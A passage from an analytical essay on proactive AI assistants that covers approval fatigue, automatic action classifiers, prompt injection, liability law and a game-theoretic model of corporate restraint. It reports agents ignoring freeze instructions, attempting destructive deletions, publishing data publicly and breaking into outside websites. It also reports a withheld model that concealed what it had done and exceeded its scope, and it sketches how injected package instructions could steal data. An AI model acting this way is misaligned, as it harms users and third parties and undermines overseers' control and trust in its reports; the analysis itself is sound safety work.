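where e runs from 0 for a question that is easy to read to 1 for one that is very hard, and w runs from 0 for a question well worth asking to 1 for a pointless one. If both questions are fairly easy to read (e = 0.2), the useful one might cost 1.3 (w = 0.1) and the needless one 2.1 (w = 0.9). An AI judge assigned the scores. When human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure about which took more effort 75 percent of the time.

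Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the task reward, the benchmark's score for completing the task. Averaged over the three limits, the score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. The agents were far from reliable even when they could ask questions without limit, and the lost points matter more when planning a family holiday than when buying a pair of shoes. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on attention by another 13 percent, with little further loss in score.

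GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model tested, though they were not the models that asked most. A company can therefore reduce the burden on users by improving its assistant's questions, without making it act on guesses more often.

These results don't justify dropping approval requests for risky actions. The budget didn't limit confirmations that the customer-service rules required, and every task began with a request, so the customer had already said roughly what they wanted. If people read three questions more carefully than thirty, budgets may have a further benefit that the experiment couldn't measure, because simulated customers don't get tired.

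AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes sorting actions that await approval by how serious they are and whether the user can undo them. The assistant would carry out minor, reversible actions and offer an undo button, list serious but reversible ones in a digest for the user to read later, and follow a rule for minor, irreversible ones. Only serious, irreversible actions would need a person's immediate judgment. AI Guild Blue is a design consultancy arguing for its own approach, but the arithmetic supports the proposal. If four of the 40 daily actions are serious and irreversible, the user can spend more than three minutes on each in the same 13 minutes of review.

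The software has to sort actions correctly, though. Accepting a meeting is usually minor and reversible, but not when the invitation comes from a rival employer and the user's boss can see the calendar. Software without this information will put the action in the wrong group, and the user will hear about it too late.

### The safeguards in dots

OpenAI combines several of these methods. Owners define what a dot may do on its own partly through a feature called Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it has read-only access to its owner's connected apps.

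Writing custom rules takes a user's attention once, and the rules then apply to every later action. But they cover only what the user foresaw. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* distinguishes between letting a dot find a better internet deal and letting it sign its owner up with a new provider. A rule against signing contracts follows that distinction, but it doesn't settle whether the dot may start a free trial that turns into a contract after a month. Pulse was meant to help people who didn't know what to ask for, and they may also have trouble thinking of the rules they need.

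User approval covers cases the rules missed if the assistant recognises an action as sensitive and the user reads the request. Read-only research prevents a dot from changing anything while it gathers information, but the dot can still see private material and is still exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in content the agent reads. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send such content to an assistant that monitors the inbox.

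A separate automatic check doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, a second program, called a classifier, examines each action Claude Code is about to take and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

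Anthropic gave the classifier the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. If a check worked as well on the errands in the earlier example, one harmful action would get through about every 23 days, and the user would spend almost no time on review. Adding the human testers would have raised the total only to 943, since they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. An approval request that people answer out of habit therefore provides very little backup for an automatic check.

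Automatic checks can also remove most interruptions. In an illustrative snapshot of its own coding work, OpenAI counted 10,000 actions by its agent Codex, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 20 seconds per request, a person would have spent four hours answering all 720, compared with one minute for three. The count doesn't show whether all 713 approved actions were safe. The other 9,280 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where mistakes can do little damage, but an assistant that sends emails and buys things has to work outside one.

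The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks are better than constant approval requests but points out that Anthropic's checks still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks (72 scenarios, each run ten times) succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials, and finding no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that might still work, in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to run a harmless-looking program that steals data.

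Actions an assistant takes unasked are also harder to check automatically. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The automatic check caught the mismatch between the request and the role. When an assistant thinks of a task itself, there is no request to compare with the action. A check can still detect a dangerous or rule-breaking action, but it has much less evidence when the only problem is that the user didn't want the action, so that judgment is left to the user or not made at all.

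### Why companies remove approval requests

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, after publishing tests in which the mode did at least as well as manual review. This fits the capability explanation, which predicts that companies will allow deeper intervention as measured error rates fall. Anthropic also stopped charging those subscribers for the check's extra computing, so it took on part of the cost of oversight.

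Anthropic also gains from the change. It says that auto mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours, and that business customers who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes. Keener users may have adopted the mode first, so it may account for only some of that difference. Anthropic compared the check with its existing system, in which people clicked through frequent requests. Manual review might have looked much better if Anthropic had also tested a system with a few well-chosen requests.

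In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for its main subscription plans. It had used the findings to strengthen the check across its products, but noted that the published data applied only to Claude Code. Coding tests are weaker support for a default that also covers other kinds of work. Anthropic may have gone ahead without more data because of commercial pressure, or because it believed that tired users were already approving almost everything.

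Amazon's new check for Kiro, launched in November, leaves the user a larger role. It approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. Kiro users had complained about constant approval requests, which is direct evidence that these customers wanted fewer of them. But they had all started the work themselves and wanted to finish it without interruption.

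### Mistakes that got through, and some that didn't

The best-documented mistakes also come from coding agents. Digital Applied reports that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit ignored 11 warnings, in capital letters, to freeze its work. The user had stated the limit repeatedly, so the problem was the agent's failure to follow rules rather than the user's fatigue.

Anthropic describes two other actions that its automatic check stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. Both times, Claude was acting on its own initiative within a job someone else had started, as a coding agent does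 when it fixes a second bug that nobody mentioned. A personal assistant could make a mistake like the first one by sharing a tax return through a public link because the attachment was too large to email.

Anthropic also examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Still, manual approval failed to stop serious unrequested actions in some sessions.

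Comparable records for personal assistants are scarce, likely in part because a wrong booking affects a single household, which has no reason to publish an account of it.

### Who bears the loss

When an assistant makes a mistake, the user normally bears the loss first, in money, time spent undoing the mistake, or embarrassment. The company loses something if it gives a refund or the customer leaves, and one overstep can damage trust for a long time. Unless the company bears enough of the loss, it will prefer its assistant to act when it is less certain than the user would want. An automatic check that the company pays for reduces the time users spend on review, but it doesn't compensate them for the mistakes it misses.

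Third parties have the least protection. Suppose an assistant holds tables at four restaurants while its user decides where to eat, and cancels three of them an hour before dinner. The user loses nothing and may be pleased, but three restaurants are left with empty tables. The restaurants never agreed to deal with the assistant and cannot change its settings.

Horvitz's rule can include such losses. Let D be the harm that a wrong action does to other people, on top of the harm C to the user. The assistant should then act only when

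p > (C + D) / (B + C + D).

In the earlier example, a right action saved the user 4 minutes and a wrong one wasted 12, so acting was better than doing nothing only if the assistant had more than a 75 percent chance of being right. If a wrong action also wastes 20 minutes of somebody else's time, the threshold rises to about 89 percent. Asking the user for approval doesn't necessarily account for that loss, since the user may give little weight to a stranger's time. In the restaurant example, the user would probably have approved all four bookings.

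Some people take more care when mistakes would affect others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all of his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to manual approval and reads each review himself. A personal assistant could likewise ask before sending any message or making any booking that affects someone other than its user. Since most errands involve other people, this would bring back many of the approval requests that users have stopped reading.

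## Whether a reactive assistant can hold its place in a competitive market

A company that sells a reactive assistant avoids most of the supervision problems that come with unrequested work, but it may lose customers to a rival whose assistant notices an unpaid bill without being asked. Gwern Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools implies that such a company cannot stay competitive for long. A simple game-theoretic model helps show when that would be true.

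### Two companies and a scandal

Suppose two companies sell equally good assistants, and each must decide whether its assistant waits for requests or acts on its own. The table shows one company's yearly profit, using invented numbers.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 6 |
| Company acts | 13 | 8 |

A company earns more by acting whatever its rival does, making 13 instead of 10 if the rival waits and 8 instead of 6 if the rival acts. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies therefore act and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had waited.

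Suppose an acting company has a chance q each year of a scandal that costs it 30, such as its assistant forwarding a medical result to the user's employer. The average yearly cost is 30q. Against a waiting rival, acting is more profitable only if 13 − 30q is more than 10, so q must be below 10 percent. Against an acting rival, it is more profitable only if 8 − 30q is more than 6, so q must be below about 7 percent.

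| Yearly chance of a scandal | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 7% | Both act |
| About 7% to 10% | One acts and the other waits |
| Above 10% | Both wait |

In the middle range, a company with a reactive assistant can stay in the market, but it earns less than its competitor. At 8 percent, the company whose assistant acts on its own earns 10.6 on average, and the company whose assistant waits for requests earns 6. If the second company switched, both would earn 5.6, so it does better by waiting.

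Improving safety can lead companies to stop holding back. If both companies improve their safeguards enough to cut the chance of a scandal from 12 percent to 6, both switch from waiting to acting. Users may well be better off, but the companies will switch even if users are not, because the 30 includes only the company's losses, not its users'.

Another assumption in the game is that a company that acts gains customers mostly from its rival. If unrequested help attracted enough new customers for each company to earn 11 when both act, both would benefit from the shift. Muse's 10 million downloads don't show which case is closer to reality, since people who install it may use ChatGPT just as much as before.

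### What would make waiting pay

Liability makes scandals more expensive. If the yearly chance of a scandal is 4 percent, both companies wait only when a scandal costs more than 75, two and a half times the original figure. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, moves slightly in this direction by barring companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for products sold from 9 December 2026, making software producers liable for defects even without proof of negligence. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would miss many of a personal assistant's ordinary mistakes, such as booking an unwanted hotel, where the user loses only money.

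Bad publicity has so far been a weak substitute. Within weeks of its launch, Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Muse was still at the top of Apple's chart in late October. Siegler thinks one breach of trust could end any of these services. The Marketplace mistake affected only one household, so it is a poor test of his claim, but it does suggest that small oversteps do a company little harm.

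Customers could also pay more for an assistant that waits to be asked. If the waiting company earned 9 instead of 6 against an acting rival, it would keep waiting even if acting carried no risk. The rival would keep acting, so the market would divide between the two kinds of assistant. There may be enough customers for this, since 41 percent of the people PYMNTS surveyed preferred AI that they activate themselves. But the rival can win them back by adding a setting that stops its assistant from acting on its own. To charge more, a reactive company would have to offer something that a setting can't, such as an assistant that is technically unable to read the inbox.

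Easy switching could help or hurt a reactive assistant. If people can move their instructions and history to another assistant in an afternoon, a company that oversteps loses more of them in a scandal. But they can also leave a reactive assistant more easily when a proactive one looks attractive, which lowers the 6.

A rule that binds both companies works more reliably. If the penalty for acting unasked is above 3, each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, and both go back to earning 10. This justifies the rule only if the unrequested help did users more harm than good. Otherwise, the companies gain from the rule at their users' expense.

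Two companies might even manage without a rule, because they meet again every year. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, and acts permanently once the other has acted. Breaking ranks gains a company 3 in the first year and loses it 2 in every later year. If it values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, waiting is at least as good when

10 / (1 − d) ≥ 13 + 8d / (1 − d),

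which rearranges to d ≥ 0.6. Most companies value next year's profit at far more than 60 percent of this year's, so the threat of retaliation should be enough.

If OpenAI and Meta both held back assistants that act on their own, a third company would probably release one anyway. Instinct had no reactive assistant to protect, so it would have gained nothing by waiting, and OpenAI and Meta couldn't have changed that with threats. OpenClaw's developers gave their software away and had no profits to lose. The large companies also couldn't safely sign an agreement to wait, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

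Informal agreements are also fragile. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by its agents, then resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon made this claim during a lawsuit, so it had a reason to make Perplexity look bad. If the claim is accurate, an agreement between only two companies failed within about a year.

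### A cancelled model and a launch the next day

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. It was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. However, Gangwar (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that in tests the model hid what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment without asking.

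Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An assistant is useless for errands if it gives up whenever a website rejects its first attempt, but if it never gives up, it may look for a way around the rejection that its user would not have allowed. Restraint therefore has a drawback even for a company that wants it, because training a model to respect limits can also make it worse at finishing the job.

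The day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched dots on the older GPT-6 Astra. Altman and other executives made an effort to reassure people that this model was much better aligned than the cancelled one, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives some support for that claim, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and had a product to launch. The overview describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

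Caution explains the cancellation better than cost does. Nothing in the reports suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was too expensive to run, and OpenAI gave up a major announcement just before its developer conference. But caution also served OpenAI's commercial interests. The company had just admitted that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian health statistics site, so another incident would have been more likely with this model and more damaging than usual.

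The restraint covered one model and lasted 50 days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI fixed the behaviour in the meantime, the delay served its purpose.

Kobie compares the decision with two earlier ones. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous, and released it in full nine months later. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to approved organisations in April 2026, and two months later put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. Those decisions concerned misuse by people, such as hacking and fake text, so they are not close parallels. But they follow the same pattern, in which a company holds back a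 particular model until it has a safer version and never gives up the kind of product it wanted to sell, although OpenAI did not delay dots as a product.

### Waitlists, latecomers and a seller of privacy

Bonifacic (2026) reports in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* that Duet still had a waitlist ten days after launch. Anthropic gave Duet a new check that screens each message for leaks of sensitive information, and had an outside firm try to break into the system. The waitlist therefore looks like caution, but cost is also a plausible explanation, because Anthropic included Duet in its existing subscriptions, where extra use raises costs but not revenue.

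A waitlist limits how many people have a proactive assistant, not what the assistant does. The main restraint on Duet's actions is that it asks first. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* promises that it "waits for your ok when it matters". In the page's main example, Duet helps a café owner open a new branch by filling in a health permit form and asking for approval to pay the $640 fee. After the owner approves the payment, Duet reports that it has also asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates. The example shows no separate request for permission to do that. Most café owners would be grateful, but the phrase "when it matters" leaves Duet to judge which actions need approval, and a company can gradually let its assistant do more without approval and never announce a change.

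At first glance, Google and Apple seem to have chosen to wait. Both already hold many people's email, calendars and contacts, so they could have offered a proactive assistant without persuading users to share much new data. Siegler found it "crazy" that Google had not moved first.

In the game, one reason for a large company to move slowly is that a scandal could also hurt its other products. If Google stands to lose 60 in a scandal rather than 30, because angry users might also leave Gmail, the thresholds halve. Google would then act only if the chance of a scandal were below 5 percent when its rival waits, or below about 3 percent when its rival acts. A startup with no other products can accept much more risk.

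This reasoning only partly fits Google's record. Google released both CC and Spark before Muse came out, so it held back only from giving its agents to everybody. It made Spark free only after the free Muse came out, which suggests that it had restricted access mainly because of computing costs and a weak rival. Apple's delay looks even less like a choice, given what Siegler calls its "myriad stumbles" in AI.

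Proton has a stronger commercial reason to be restrained. The Swiss company sells encrypted email and an AI assistant called Lumo, and its *What is proactive AI* (2026) says it will explain what privacy users give up to agents such as Muse and Instinct. Because Proton cannot read the email it stores, software on its servers cannot monitor the inbox for tasks. This is a firmer commitment than a rival's off switch, because Proton would have to rebuild its product to start monitoring email, while Meta could turn Muse's monitoring back on.

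However, Proton loses little by having its assistant wait for requests. Its customers chose it for privacy, and many would leave if it started monitoring them. Its restraint can therefore last, but that doesn't show that a mass-market company could stay competitive by doing the same. Even Proton's restraint may not be permanent, because an assistant that ran entirely on the user's phone could look for tasks in the inbox without sending the emails to anyone.

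In all of these cases, asking for approval lasted longer than any other form of restraint, and Muse, dots and Duet all still ask before spending money. In the game, asking for approval is a middle option between waiting and acting that keeps most of the 13 and avoids much of the 30.

### Proposals to keep AI from acting

Some researchers think companies should not build capable agents at all, at least for now. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Neither part has goals in the world or tries to please anybody. A user could ask how likely a medicine is to cause a rash, but could not tell the system to order a different medicine.

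A Scientist AI is more restricted than a reactive assistant, which will still book a flight when its user asks. But it is less restricted in another way, because it can be part of a proactive product. A company could run a Scientist AI every morning to estimate which of the user's bills is most likely to go unpaid, then send the answer as a notification. The system would have no goals, but the company's timer would start the work without a request from the user.

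A company that sold only a Scientist AI would be like the waiting company that earns 6. It couldn't match a rival that completes the errand, so the proposal probably needs coordination or public funding to replace agents. Bengio also founded a nonprofit, LawZero, which can develop the idea without having to win customers, but others can still sell agents.

The proposal's second use needs much less cooperation. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. A single company can adopt this and still sell an agent, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already run automatic checks. The guardrail would make agents safer without making them wait for requests, and it could encourage companies to let agents do more by lowering the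 chance of a scandal.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025), then at the AI company Hugging Face, set a different limit on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between options, calls tools, or decides whether to take another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build the top one, though they see benefits in systems that leave people some control.

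Their ranking measures autonomy, so an assistant can take a good deal of initiative and still rank low. Pulse picked its own subjects every night, but it would rank low because it only wrote. A coding agent that works for six hours on a developer's instructions would rank near the top. The maker of a personal assistant that makes unprompted suggestions and waits for approval would lose little by complying with the proposal, so it wouldn't need an agreement with rivals. But a maker of coding agents that complied alone would lose much of its business, because its customers pay for an agent that writes and runs code.

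Both proposals respond to risks much larger than a mistaken hotel booking, such as people losing control of very capable systems. If those risks are real, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought an assistant. Customers would bear only a tiny part of it, so they would have little reason to pay for restraint. The case for binding rules would then be much stronger than if the only harm were annoying notifications.

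### The user's request in court

The most important ruling on shopping agents so far depends partly on who started the work. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. A district court ordered the agent off Amazon's site in March 2026, but the federal appeals court for the western states lifted that order on 4 August.

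The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court took "whoever" to mean a person, and asked which person had accessed Amazon's computers. When a user tells Comet's agent to find a product, the agent sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed the site, using the agent as a tool.

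The court noted that the agent "relies on direction from the user", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). An always-on agent may not meet either condition. Each dot has its own cloud computer, so OpenAI's machines, not the user's, would contact the shop. And if a dot checks television prices because it noticed an old receipt, its owner has not told it to. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents with greater autonomy or more direct contact with a website could still expose their makers to liability.

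On this reading, the law gives reactive assistants a modest advantage. It also gives companies a reason to keep approval requests even if users have stopped reading them, since a click on "approve" is evidence that the user directed the purchase. The click would not show that the user directed the searches the assistant ran beforehand. No court has decided a case about unrequested searches, and this court expressly declined to set general rules for agents.

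The ruling is also provisional, because it concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the matter, according to FindLaw. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, which could matter more than the hacking law. Ropes & Gray point to the data company hiQ, which won in the same court when LinkedIn accused it of illegally copying public profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

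Amazon has also acted outside the courts. TechSpot reports that it blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Blocking hurts proactive assistants but doesn't favour reactive ones, because a blocked agent cannot buy a kettle even when its user asks for one. Amazon is developing its own assistant, so its view of how agents should behave may not be neutral.

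Consent rules have affected where assistants launch more than what they do. European data protection law requires a legal basis for processing personal information, and an inbox contains a lot of information about people other than its owner. If that law is why OpenAI left Europe out of the first release of dots, it delayed the European release by only about nine weeks. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta for building its chatbot into WhatsApp without users having asked for it. The authority was concerned that Meta might be using WhatsApp's popularity to shut out rival chatbots, so the case is more about how freely people can choose an assistant than about what the assistant may do.

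California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating chatbots that write first. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not stop a chatbot from starting a conversation, and it does not cover assistants that only carry out tasks. An earlier draft would also have restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. Meta's Project Omni limits were stricter than the law about starting conversations, since they let a bot write first only to someone who had recently sent it five messages.

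### How phone makers limited notifications

Mobile apps went through a similar change after Apple opened push notifications to iPhone developers in 2009, which let apps interrupt people. Apps that sent more notifications brought more people back, and a developer who sent fewer risked being forgotten, much like the company that waits in the two-company game.

Phone makers' control over the screen was the main limit on notifications. Apple required each app to ask permission before sending any, and for years it banned notifications used for advertising. In 2020 it began allowing them for users who opted in. On Android phones, apps could send notifications by default until 2022, when Google's Android 13 made new apps ask first. Every developer had to follow these rules at the same time, so complying put none of them at a disadvantage. The limits therefore didn't depend on legislation or on developers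 trusting one another.

People still received plenty of notifications under the rules. Developers learned to ask for permission when people were likely to say yes, and a person who wants delivery updates from a shop may have to accept its promotions too. But the rules gave people a choice that most individual developers had no incentive to offer.

The same controls apply to Muse's phone app, but they cover only part of what a proactive assistant does. Turning off Muse's notifications doesn't stop it from reading the inbox or working in a browser on Meta's servers. Instinct and dots can also text people, which requires no notification permission from the phone. A comparable rule for assistants would have to govern access to email, calendars and payments, and require separate permissions for reading on request and for continuous monitoring.

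Apple and Google also control much of that access. They had little to lose when they restricted notifications, because other companies' apps were sending most of them. Now Google sells a proactive assistant that competes with Muse and dots, and Apple has been preparing one. A strict permission screen that applied only to other companies' assistants would protect users from unwanted monitoring and Google and Apple from competition, and regulators would struggle to tell which purpose it served.
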